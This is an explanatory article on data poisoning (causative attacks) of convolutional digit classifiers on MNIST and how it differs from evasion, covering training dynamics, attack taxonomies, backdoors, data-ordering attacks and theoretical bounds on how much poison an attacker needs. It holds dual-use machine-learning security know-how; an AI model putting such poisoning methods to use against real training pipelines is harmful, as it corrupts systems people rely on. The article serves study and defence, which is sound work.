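# Data poisoning of convolutional classifiers on MNIST, and how it differs from evasion

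## MNIST, convolutional networks and how training data shape a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today learn to do this from labelled examples. In data poisoning, which security researchers also call a causative attack, an attacker corrupts some of these examples so that the trained classifier makes errors that suit the attacker. It differs from evasion, where the attacker does not interfere with training but alters an input to the trained classifier.

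Much of the experimental work on both poisoning and evasion uses the same small test case, a convolutional neural network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Although an attack on a digit reader poses little threat in itself, the case is useful because researchers can retrain the network many times, changing only the data, and measure the effect of each change.

### The MNIST digits

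MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each shows one handwritten digit on a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and has a label from 0 to 9. Each image consists of 784 numbers between 0 and 255, which experimenters usually divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1.

The digits began as material for a competition that the US Census Bureau and the standards agency NIST organised after the 1990 census to find out how well machines could read handwriting. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the competition. The training digits came from 2,100 Census field workers, and the test digits from 500 high-school students who filled in forms as a short class exercise. Most competitors complained that the test digits looked different from the training digits and were harder to read.

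NIST checked the complaint with a simple classifier that labels a digit by its resemblance to stored examples. When the stored examples came from Census workers, the classifier misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits and 6.8% of the students' digits. When they came from students, it misread 3.5% of the Census digits and 3.8% of other students' digits. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the training data alone accounted for the difference. Some of the errors came from the European seven with a crossbar, which was much more common among the students. Kodak entered two versions of its system that differed only in their training sets. Adding crossed sevens to the second version's training set lowered the error on the test digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. Neither case involved an attack, but a poisoner also relies on changes in the training examples to change the classifier.

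MNIST (the M stands for "modified") fixed this mismatch. As *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains, its makers put digits by 250 of the students in a new training set and digits by the other 250 in a new test set, and added Census workers' digits to bring each set up to 60,000. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the middle of the 28 by 28 grid. They then used only 10,000 of the test images. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the NIST originals.

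This preparation makes the task easy. Each image contains one digit, at a standard size and position, and there are about 6,000 training examples of each class. Even so, LeCun and colleagues report that a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class and picks the class with the largest sum, gets 12% of the test images wrong. Their convolutional network, LeNet-5, got 0.95% wrong with only about 60,000 adjustable numbers, which makes it tiny by present standards.

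### A small convolutional network, layer by layer

A convolutional network improves on the linear classifier by first detecting small local shapes and then combining them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the full architecture of the network it attacks, which has two convolutional layers and reaches 99.5% accuracy on clean MNIST digits. The last column below lists how many adjustable numbers each layer has, including one additive constant (a bias) for every filter and unit.

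| Layer | Computation | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 filters of 5 × 5, then ReLU | 16 maps of 24 × 24 | 416 |
| First pooling | average of each 2 × 2 block | 16 maps of 12 × 12 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 32 filters of 5 × 5 across all 16 maps, then ReLU | 32 maps of 8 × 8 | 12,832 |
| Second pooling | average of each 2 × 2 block | 32 maps of 4 × 4 | 0 |
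| First fully connected | 512 weighted sums, then ReLU | 512 numbers | 262,656 |
| Second fully connected | 10 weighted sums, then softmax | 10 probabilities | 5,130 |

A filter in the first layer is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the 25 products and adds the bias. It then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats. If K is the filter, b its bias and x the image, the output at position (i, j) is

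z(i, j) = b + Σ K(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v), with u and v running from 0 to 4.

A 5-by-5 filter fits in 24 positions along each side of a 28-by-28 image, so each filter produces a 24-by-24 map of numbers. For example, a filter with positive weights down one column and negative weights down the next gives large values wherever the image has a vertical edge. The same 25 weights are used across the whole image, which keeps the number of weights low and lets the network detect a stroke anywhere in the image.

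ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Convolution, averaging and weighted sums are all linear operations, and a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one. Without ReLU, the network's ten scores would therefore be no more expressive than those of the linear classifier with 12% error.

Pooling shrinks each map by averaging blocks of four neighbouring values. The exact position of a stroke varies from writer to writer, and LeCun and colleagues argued that keeping it too precisely does harm. The second convolution works like the first, except that each of its filters spans all 16 maps at once and so can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and line endings. After the second pooling the image has become 512 numbers. A fully connected layer computes weighted sums of all of them, and a final layer produces ten scores,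 one per digit. Softmax turns the scores z₀ to z₉ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), with k running from 0 to 9.

The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

Other poisoning studies attack networks similar to LeNet-5. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses one that also has two convolutional layers, but its pooling keeps the largest value in a block instead of the average, and it has a single fully connected layer. Its clean accuracy is 99.13%. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) say they attacked the network of LeCun and colleagues, but the implementation they used has more than 450,000 adjustable numbers, over seven times as many as LeNet-5. Figures for "the MNIST network" may therefore not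 be directly comparable across papers.

### Training, and the pull of each example

The adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights or parameters, start out random. Training sets them by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. For an image x with label y it is

ℓ(w; x, y) = −log p(y),

where w stands for all the weights together and p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At a probability of 0.001 the loss is 6.9. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

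ŵ = arg min over w of (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

The training data are the only part of the formula that comes from outside the network. Anyone who changes the examples therefore changes the function that training minimises and the weights that training produces.

The standard method of minimisation is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased a little. Taking a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. In practice the program computes each step from a batch of B examples instead of the whole set:

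w ← w − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the examples in the batch.

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Lu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with batches of 1,000 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Their clean training set had 42,000 images, so each epoch took 42 steps and the full run took 4,200.

Every example in a batch contributes exactly one gradient term to the step, and the update rule gives each term the same weight regardless of where the example came from. This is the channel that poisoning uses. Suppose an attacker adds m images to n clean ones. The ratio m/n is the poison fraction, written ρ. With 42,000 clean images, a poison fraction of 3% means 1,260 poisoned images. The whole set then has 43,260 images, of which the poisoned share is ρ/(1 + ρ), or 2.9%, and an average batch of 1,000 contains about 29 of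 them. The gradient over the full set becomes

g = [1/(1 + ρ)] · g(clean) + [ρ/(1 + ρ)] · g(poison),

where g(clean) and g(poison) are the average gradients of the two groups.

A weight of 2.9% can still matter, because some examples affect training more than others. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class c is p(c) − 1 for the labelled class and p(c) for every other class. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 7 a probability of 0.99 for "7" and 0.001 for "1". If the picture is labelled 7, the derivative for the "7" score has a size of only 0.01. If it is labelled 1, the derivatives have a size of 0.99 for the "7" score, which training lowers, and 0.999 for the "1" score, which training raises. At the level of the scores, the picture therefore has about a hundred times as much effect when its label contradicts what the network has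 learned as when it agrees.

The clean examples counteract the poisoned ones as training proceeds. At weights that minimise the clean loss, g(clean) is zero, so at first only the poisoned examples move the weights. As the weights move, the network assigns a lower probability to the correct label for the thousands of genuine sevens, so their losses rise and their gradients oppose further movement. Training settles where the clean and poisoned gradients cancel. How far that point is from the clean solution depends on which images the attacker adds and on whether the network can fit them without fitting the clean ones less well.

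Real training only approximates ŵ. Gu and colleagues note that finding the true minimum is generally computationally intractable and that practitioners rely on heuristics. A network trained twice on the same images, from different random starting weights, ends up with somewhat different weights and misclassifies a somewhat different handful of digits. Attackers who prepare poison in advance and anyone who measures the damage have to account for this variation.

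### Data splits and the measurement of damage

A network can reach low loss on its training images and still fail on new ones. LeNet-5 ended with an error of 0.35% on its training images and 0.95% on the test images. Experimenters therefore use three separate sets. They fit the weights on the training set, and use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only to measure final performance. MNIST comes with only a training set and a test set, so experimenters take the validation set from the training images. Lu and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation.

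In poisoning research, the attacker often also uses the validation set to judge which poisoned images do the most harm. As Muñoz-González and colleagues note, the damage measured on that set is then a biased estimate. An unbiased estimate requires images that neither the attacker nor the defender has used.

Test accuracy predicts performance on future inputs only if training examples, test examples and future inputs are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This assumption failed for the Census digits, and much smaller mismatches can also lower accuracy. A rounding error in the software that made MNIST left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images. Poisoning and evasion both violate the assumption, poisoning by altering the training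 data and evasion by altering the inputs to the trained classifier.

The basic measure of general damage is the accuracy drop. Lu and colleagues train a network on the clean set, then train it again from scratch, with the same settings, on the clean and poisoned images together. The drop is the first test accuracy minus the second, in percentage points. On 10,000 test images, a one-point drop means 100 more errors. A network with 99.13% accuracy makes 87 errors, so a one-point drop more than doubles them.

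Small drops need a check against chance. Yadav and Bottou give the usual 95% margin for an error rate ν measured on n images as about 2√(ν(1 − ν)/n), which for 1% of 10,000 images comes to 100 errors, give or take 20. A comparison of two networks on the same images can be much sharper. Let a be the number of images that only the poisoned network gets wrong and b the number that only the clean network gets wrong. The poisoned network is worse, with 95% confidence, if

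a − b ≥ 1.7 · √(a + b).

If poisoning causes 130 new errors and corrects 30 old ones, the difference of 100 far exceeds the threshold of about 22. With 20 new errors and 15 corrections, the difference of 5 is below the threshold of 10, so a reported drop of 0.05 points may be due to chance. This test compares only two particular trained networks, so a small drop also has to persist when the networks are retrained from new random weights.

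Over twenty-five years of experiments, researchers may also have gradually tuned their networks to the same 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou used the recovered images to check. Their version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the standard test images and 1.08% of the 50,000 fresh ones, and the error rates of other networks rose similarly. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Published MNIST accuracies are therefore slightly too high, but differences in accuracy between two networks, including accuracy drops, are more reliable.

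## What makes an attack causative or exploratory

The terms causative and exploratory come from research on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on such systems by three properties: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates poisoning from evasion.

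### Three properties of an attack

Influence describes whether the attacker can reach the training data, as in a causative attack, or only the finished classifier, as in an exploratory one. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described exploratory attacks mainly as ways of discovering information, for example by sending the classifier inputs and observing its outputs. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues emphasized exploiting mistakes that the classifier already makes, which is closer to the current meaning of evasion.

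Security violation refers to the type of harm an attack causes. These researchers considered systems that classify inputs as malicious or benign. An integrity attack gets malicious input classified as benign (a false negative). An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually through false positives that block legitimate input. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from the classifier's responses.

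Attacks range in specificity from targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed by causing any error in a broad class.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the combinations with spam. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer first sends harmless messages that contain the words of a planned advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so after retraining it lets the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer fills spam with words from ordinary mail, and the retrained filter starts to block legitimate messages. Both attacks depend on the defender retraining on the attacker's messages.

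In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer misspells or replaces suspicious words until the existing filter passes the message. In the example of an exploratory availability attack, the spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack hardly involves the classifier. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning component of a system. They suspected that attackers with no influence over training have easier ways to deny service.

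### The two games

The 2010 paper formalizes the influence property by describing each kind of attack as a game in which the defender chooses how to train and the attacker chooses how to generate data.

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defender's move | Choose a learning procedure H | Choose a learning procedure H |
| 2. Attacker's move | Choose a procedure A_E for the test data | Choose A_E, and also a procedure A_T for the training data |
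| 3. Training data | Draw a set X from a distribution P_T that the attacker does not control | Draw X from the distribution P_T that A_T produces |
| 4. Training | Compute the classifier f = H(X) | Compute f = H(X) |
| 5. Test data | Compute P_E = A_E(X, f) and draw a set E from it | Compute P_E = A_E(X, f) and draw E from it |
| 6. Cost | Add up C(x, f(x), y) over E | Add up C(x, f(x), y) over E |

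Here C(x, f(x), y) is the defender's cost when the classifier outputs f(x) for an input x whose true label is y. If every error has a cost of 1 and every correct answer has a cost of 0, the total cost over the test set is the number of errors. The other two properties determine how C weights different errors. In a targeted integrity attack, C is high for false negatives on a few inputs, while in an indiscriminate availability attack, the cost is spread over many false positives.

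The attacker moves second and may know H. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is common in computer security. But A_T must run before f exists, whereas A_E can take f as an argument. A poisoner therefore has to predict what classifier training will produce from the altered data. An evader can study or query the finished classifier and adjust an input until its classification changes. How much the attacker actually knows about X and f depends on the setting.

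Under this notation, the attacker also controls all of P_T, while in practice attackers control only part of the training data. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. In an insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of examples with any content. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the existing examples, but only slightly. On MNIST, an insertion attacker adds images, and the poison fraction ρ measures the budget. An alteration attacker changes existing images, usually within a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

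Huang and colleagues also merged the two games into one, in which an exploratory attacker does not use the training procedure. A causative attacker can coordinate both procedures but does not have to. For example, when Huang and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes to make it block legitimate mail, they assumed no control over the legitimate messages it would later receive.

### Poisoning, evasion and ten classes

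Huang and colleagues already wrote of attackers who "poison" a learner or "evade" a detector, alongside the formal terms. By 2017 the informal words had largely taken over. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe poisoning and evasion as the more common names for causative and exploratory attacks, as does *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017). In its terminology for attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, and treats privacy attacks as a separate group.

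The terms "causative" and "exploratory" do not correspond exactly to "poisoning" and "evasion". Exploratory attacks include probing and privacy attacks, which need not cause misclassification. Biggio and Roli call an attack causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, while Barreno and colleagues require only influence over training.

Work on deep networks introduced other terms for these attacks. Biggio and Roli trace evasion research to studies of spam filters in 2004, but many researchers came to the subject after 2014, through altered images that fool deep networks. Some of them call poisoned data "adversarial training examples" and evasive inputs "adversarial test examples". The first term is easy to confuse with adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which the defender trains on altered images with their correct labels.

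The original taxonomy does not fully cover MNIST, because Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to two classes and left larger numbers to future work. With two classes, a misclassified input can receive only one wrong answer. In MNIST, a misread 7 can be classified as any of nine other digits, and an attacker may care which. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore added a property they call error specificity, which distinguishes error-generic attackers, who want any wrong answer, from error-specific attackers, who want a particular one.

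They express the difference as two objectives. Let V be a set of validation images with their correct labels, and let ŵ be the weights learned from the clean and poisoned data together. The error-generic attacker chooses the poison to maximise the loss L(V, ŵ). The error-specific attacker makes a copy of the set, V′, with the labels the attacker wants the network to give, and chooses the poison to minimise L(V′, ŵ). To make the network read sevens as ones and otherwise work normally, the attacker labels the sevens in V′ as 1 and leaves every other label correct.

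Error specificity is independent of the choice between targeted and indiscriminate attacks. An attacker may want one particular 7 to be classified as a 1, or as anything except a 7. Much of the evasion literature, however, uses "targeted" for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class. Muñoz-González and colleagues rejected that usage because it causes confusion, but NIST still follows both conventions, one for evasion and the other for poisoning. A "targeted attack on a 7" may therefore mean an attack on one specific image or an attack that produces one specific error.

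The terms "integrity" and "availability" also need reinterpreting for MNIST, since no digit is malicious. Under NIST's scheme, which works well enough here, poisoning that degrades the classifier on all inputs is an availability attack, and poisoning that changes its answer on a few chosen inputs is an integrity attack.

### One error produced in two ways

A classifier much simpler than a convolutional network can show the difference between the attacks. Suppose each input is a single number and there are two classes with ten training points each. The first class has a mean of 2 and the second a mean of 6. Training computes the two means and places a boundary halfway between them, at 4. The classifier assigns inputs below the boundary to the first class and inputs above it to the second, so it correctly classifies an input at 4.5 that belongs to the second class.

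A poisoner adds two points at 12 and labels them as the first class. The mean of that class becomes

(10 × 2 + 2 × 12) / 12 = 3.67,

and the boundary moves to (3.67 + 6)/2, or about 4.83. The classifier now assigns the input at 4.5 to the first class, although nobody has touched that input.

An evader who wants the same error cannot move the boundary from 4, so they have to change the input from 4.5 to something below 4, such as 3.9.

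In general, m points at position a, added to a class of n points with mean μ, shift the boundary by

m(a − μ) / [2(n + m)].

One point at 12 would move it only to about 4.45, just short of the input at 4.5. One point beyond 13 would be enough. If the defender rejected all training values above 8, the attacker would need three points. The harm depends on how many points the attacker adds and how extreme they can be. MNIST pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot move an image arbitrarily far, as they could a point on this line.

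The poisoner's shift also affects inputs that the poisoner may not care about. Suppose that new inputs in each class follow a normal distribution around the original means with a standard deviation of 1. Before the attack, the classifier gets 2.3% of each class wrong. Afterwards it gets 12.2% of the second class wrong and only 0.2% of the first, so the overall error rises from 2.3% to 6.2% if the classes are equally common. Even a poisoner with a single target would cause this accuracy drop of about 3.9 points, whereas an evader would cause none. A flexible network can change its answer on one input with far less effect on others, which makes targeted poisoning harder to notice in such a network.

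| | Causative attack (poisoning) | Exploratory attack (evasion) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to influence the training data | A way to submit inputs, usually with some knowledge of the classifier or its answers |
| Timing | Before or during training or retraining | Any time after training |
| What the attacker alters | Training examples and, through them, the weights | The test input only |
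| Who is harmed | Anyone whose inputs now get a wrong answer | Whoever relies on the answer to the altered input |
| Persistence | Until the defender retrains without the poison | For each altered input, although an attacker may reuse an alteration |
| Repair | Find the poison, remove it and retrain | Make the classifier less sensitive to alterations, or screen its inputs |

Poisoning and evasion need different repairs. If the defender deletes the two points at 12 and retrains, the boundary returns to 4, which undoes the poisoning. Retraining on the same clean points doesn't stop evasion, because the boundary is again at 4 and an input at 3.9 still gets through. NIST's recommended measures against poisoning therefore include cleaning the training set and using training methods that tolerate some bad data, while those against evasion include adversarial training and methods that prove the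 classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the input.

Poisoning and evasion also differ in how they can be detected. NIST notes that poisoning meant to degrade a classifier generally shows up in ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. An evasion attack cannot be detected from accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Cases near the line

The distinction is less clear when a system keeps learning from the inputs it receives, because an input altered for evasion can also poison the training set. Suppose the classifier assigns the evader's input at 3.9 to the first class, and the defender then adds it to the training set with that label. The mean of the first class rises to 2.17 and the boundary to 4.09, so the classifier now misclassifies an unaltered input from the second class at 4.05.

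Barreno and colleagues analysed an attack on a detector that accepts any point within a fixed distance of the mean of its training data and retrains on the points it accepts. The attacker repeatedly submits points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest to an input that the detector currently rejects. Retraining on these points moves the mean towards that input until the accepted region includes it. Barreno and colleagues class the attack as causative, even though the attacker only sends inputs to a trained classifier.

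An attacker can also use poisoning to escape detection later. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a large network and looks for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is training, so that a later surge looks normal. When the junk raised average traffic by 10%, the detector missed 28% of denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%. They call this share the "evasion success", but the attack is causative because the junk traffic made the detector learn the wrong pattern.

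In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response to a trigger pattern during training, then adds the trigger to a test image to activate that response. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Other poisoning attacks work on unaltered test inputs, a property that *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* calls "clean-test". A backdoor still counts as causative because the network learned its response to the trigger from the attacker's training data.

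The type of alteration does not determine whether an attack is causative or exploratory. Small, bounded pixel changes are typical of evasion, but in *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou make them to training images so that the trained classifier errs on clean test images. Their attack is therefore causative.

An attacker may even leave every training example intact and change only the order in which the network sees them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this method to disrupt training and to plant backdoors. It would fail against the classifier on the line, since a mean is the same in any order. It works on networks because gradient descent computes each step at the weights that earlier steps have produced. For two batches with losses L₁ and L₂, starting weights w₁ and learning rate η, the weights after both steps are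 approximately

w₃ ≈ w₁ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂) + η² ∇²L₂ ∇L₁,

where ∇²L₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₂ and all derivatives are taken at w₁. If the batches change places, the last term becomes η² ∇²L₁ ∇L₂, while the rest stays the same.

The order of training examples can change the result even in a network with a single weight. Let the weight start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and losses L₁ = ½(w − 1)² and L₂ = ½(w + 1)². If L₁ comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. If L₂ comes first, it moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The difference is small, but training takes thousands of steps, and an attacker can choose the order throughout.

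Shumailov and colleagues say such an attacker could hide in places including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the software meant to shuffle the data. The attacker does not need access to the victim's network and can estimate the network's losses by training a separate one on the same batches. The causative game does not allow for this attack, because its attacker chooses a distribution from which the training set is sampled. The attack still fits the broader definition of a causative attack, since it changes what the network learns by controlling how the training data reach it.

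Some attacks during training leave the data alone and instead edit the weights directly or tamper with the training code. NIST also counts these as poisoning attacks, but reserves the term data poisoning for attacks that insert or modify training samples.

### Did the attacker's data change the weights?

Specialists sometimes apply the labels inconsistently. NIST cites work by Kearns and Li as an early example of evasion, but Barreno and colleagues class it as causative because Kearns and Li studied attackers who control some of the training examples.

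*Analysis Of Causative Attack Over MNIST Dataset Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) appears to label an exploratory attack as causative. It describes an experiment with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. According to the abstract, the generated digits caused "the original CNN classifier" to mislabel them. The abstract presents a change to the input data as a causative attack, but it does not mention adding the generated digits to a training set or retraining the classifier.

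Based on the abstract alone, this attack is exploratory, because the word "original" suggests that the classifier had finished training before it was given the generated digits. If the body of the paper describes a retraining step, the attack is causative. The use of a GAN does not settle which type it is, because other researchers have used GANs to generate poisoned training data.

Whether an attack is causative or exploratory depends on whether the attacker's data, or the attacker's control over the data, changed the classifier's weights. An experimenter can check by comparing the classifier's predictions on a set of unaltered images before and after the attack. Evasion leaves these predictions unchanged because the weights and images are the same. To test for poisoning, the experimenter compares networks trained with and without the attacker's interference, using the same random starting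 weights if possible and several runs of each kind if not.

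## Theory: how much corrupted data an attacker needs

Two poisoned points among twenty clean ones were enough to mislead the classifier on the number line. Theorists have taken two approaches to studying how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Some look for the largest amount that the best possible learner could withstand. Others fix the type of classifier and work out which weights an attacker could make it learn.

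### A limit on every learner

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that can request examples of either of two classes. With probability λ, each request returns an input chosen by the attacker and presented as an example of the requested class. The attacker knows the true rule and the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. The learner must, with high probability, find a classifier whose error on each class is below a target α.

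They proved that no learner can guarantee this if λ is at least α/(1 + α). Since λ is the poisoned share of the data, ρ/(1 + ρ), the condition holds exactly when the poison fraction ρ is at least the target error α.

The proof uses two rival rules that the attacker makes indistinguishable. Suppose the task is to tell sevens from ones and only four images exist: an ordinary seven, an ordinary one, and two ambiguous shapes, A and B. Under the first rule, A is a seven and B is a one. The second rule swaps them. Under either rule, each class contains one ambiguous shape, which makes up a share α of that class. The attacker takes the ambiguous shape that is really a one and presents it as a seven whenever possible.

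| What the learner gets when it asks for a seven | Probability if the first rule is true | Probability if the second rule is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seven | (1 − λ)(1 − α) | (1 − λ)(1 − α) |
| Shape A | (1 − λ)α, genuine | λ, poison |
| Shape B | λ, poison | (1 − λ)α, genuine |

The two columns of probabilities are equal when λ = (1 − λ)α, which gives λ = α/(1 + α). The attacker does the same with the ones.

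For a target of α = 1%, the critical share is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. Out of 10,100 supposed sevens, the learner receives on average 9,900 ordinary ones, 100 of shape A and 100 of shape B, whichever rule is true. A classifier that misreads the genuine ambiguous shape gets 1% of sevens wrong, so it misses the target. No classifier can be right under both rules, and more data or computing power doesn't help the learner choose between them. An attacker with a larger share can produce the same mix by submitting honest examples part of the time.

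Kearns and Li also proved that if λ is below α/4, a classifier that comes close to minimising the number of disagreements with a large enough sample meets the target. For α = 1%, the largest share that a learner can tolerate in the worst case therefore lies between 0.25% and 0.99%, although finding such a classifier may take an impractical amount of computation.

These limits describe the worst case. The learner has to succeed on every possible distribution of examples, so the proof can use one in which a rare shape has exactly the frequency α and the ordinary images give no clue to its class. In MNIST, handwritten sevens resemble one another, so thousands of clean examples help a network to read an unusual one. The bound therefore doesn't imply that 1% poison would cause a 1% error on MNIST. It also doesn't cap the damage at about that level, because ordinary training is not the best possible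 learning method.

For linear classifiers, the share of corrupted training data that a learner can tolerate depends on what is assumed about the data. According to *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021), Kearns and Li's general analysis makes no assumptions about the distribution and guarantees tolerance only for a share on the order of α/d, where α is the target error and d is the number of input values. In *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Shen (2024) shows that an efficient learner can tolerate a constant share, which does not shrink with the target error, if the distribution is suitable and the gap between the classes is wide.

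The amount of corrupted data needed also depends on the attacker's powers. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare attackers who corrupt a random subset of the examples with those who choose which examples to corrupt. They find that the comparison differs dramatically between learning under any distribution and learning under a fixed one. Random mistakes are much less harmful than either kind of attack. Kearns and Li note that when the only errors are random wrong labels, efficient learners for some classes of rules can tolerate any error rate below 50%.

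### Which weights can poison produce?

For a given dataset and type of classifier, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which weights an attacker can induce. They call a set of weights w poisoning reachable if some set of poisoned examples makes the gradient over the whole training set zero at w. This requires

g(clean; w) + ρ · g(poison; w) = 0.

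The poison's average gradient must point exactly opposite to the clean gradient and be 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the poison fraction. When ρ is 3%, that is about 33 times as large. Whether this is possible depends on how large a gradient a single example can produce in that direction.

In least-squares regression, an extreme enough example can produce a gradient of any size, so an attacker with unrestricted inputs can induce any weights with any amount of poison, however small. In logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax with cross-entropy, the attacker needs a minimum amount of poison.

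To derive it, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let x̃ = y·x. The loss is log(1 + exp(−w·x̃)) and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + exp(w·x̃)). Write t for w·x̃, which is positive if w classifies the example as labelled and grows with confidence. The inner product of w with the example's gradient is then

−t/(1 + eᵗ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − 1)·exp(t − 1) = 1/e. Lambert's function W(z) is the solution s of s·exp(s) = z, so t = 1 + W(1/e), or about 1.28. At this point the inner product reaches its minimum of −W(1/e), about −0.28. The most useful poisoned example is therefore one whose label has a probability of about 78% under the target weights. If the target weights are much more confident than that about an example, its gradient almost vanishes. If they misclassify it, the inner product has the wrong sign.

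Now take the inner product of w with both sides of the reachability condition:

⟨w, g(clean)⟩ = −ρ · ⟨w, g(poison)⟩ ≤ ρ · W(1/e).

The attacker therefore needs a poison fraction of at least

τ = ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / W(1/e),

or τ = 0 if the inner product is negative. If it is 0.14, the threshold is 0.14/0.28, or about 50%. With 10,000 clean images, the attacker would have to add about 5,000 poisoned ones, a third of the resulting set. No choice of images could achieve the same weights with substantially fewer.

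For a two-class linear classifier, meeting the threshold is also sufficient if the attacker can use any input. Each example's gradient is a multiple of the example itself, so if the attacker places all the poison on the line through g(clean), the poisoned gradients lie on that line too. The attacker then only has to get their size right, which is possible whenever ρ is at least τ. On MNIST, meeting the threshold is still necessary but may not be sufficient, because the limits on pixel values may rule out the required images.

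The threshold applies to exact weights, and classifiers that make identical predictions can have different thresholds. Lu and colleagues show this with three training points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, with only the middle one labelled negative. Logistic regression trained on the clean data classifies every point as positive, with a probability of two thirds. Doubling the weights raises the probability to 80% without changing any predictions, but reaching these weights requires a poison fraction of about 67%. If the attacker instead targets half the original weights, the threshold is zero, and any amount of poison is enough if the inputs can be sufficiently extreme.

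### Why the test is weaker for networks

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. Its gradient must be zero, so a version of the threshold remains a necessary condition. With c classes, W((c − 1)/e) replaces W(1/e). For ten digits this constant is about 1.10, which makes the threshold roughly a quarter of the two-class value.

Meeting the threshold is not sufficient, because the poison must also cancel the gradient of every weight in the earlier layers. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that images can produce only some of the gradients that an attacker with direct access to the gradients could choose. Comparing the number of pixels with the number of weights does not show whether suitable images exist. The network in the BadNets study has about 281,000 weights,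 and an MNIST image has only 784 pixels, but 1,260 poisoned images have almost a million pixels between them. Lu and colleagues offer no simple test for this either.

Even if such images exist, training may not arrive at the target weights. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a minimum. A network's loss can also have zero gradient at a maximum or a saddle point, and it can have many separate minima. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² has zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1. Gradient descent with small steps ends at −1 from a negative starting weight and at 1 from a positive one, and stays at 0 only if it starts there. Lu and colleagues require only a zero gradient at the target weights, which is a weaker condition than a minimum. An attacker who meets this condition for a network still has to retrain it to find out whether the poison works.

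### Overwriting the weights as a yardstick

An attacker who could edit the weights directly would face none of these obstacles, so Lu and colleagues used direct edits to judge how much more damage was possible than poisoning had caused. They used an existing method that changes the weights in a harmful direction, up to a set size relative to the original weights. On the MNIST CNN, a relative change of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 24.78 percentage points. A relative change of 1 lowered it by 86.15 points, to 13%, which is little better than guessing.

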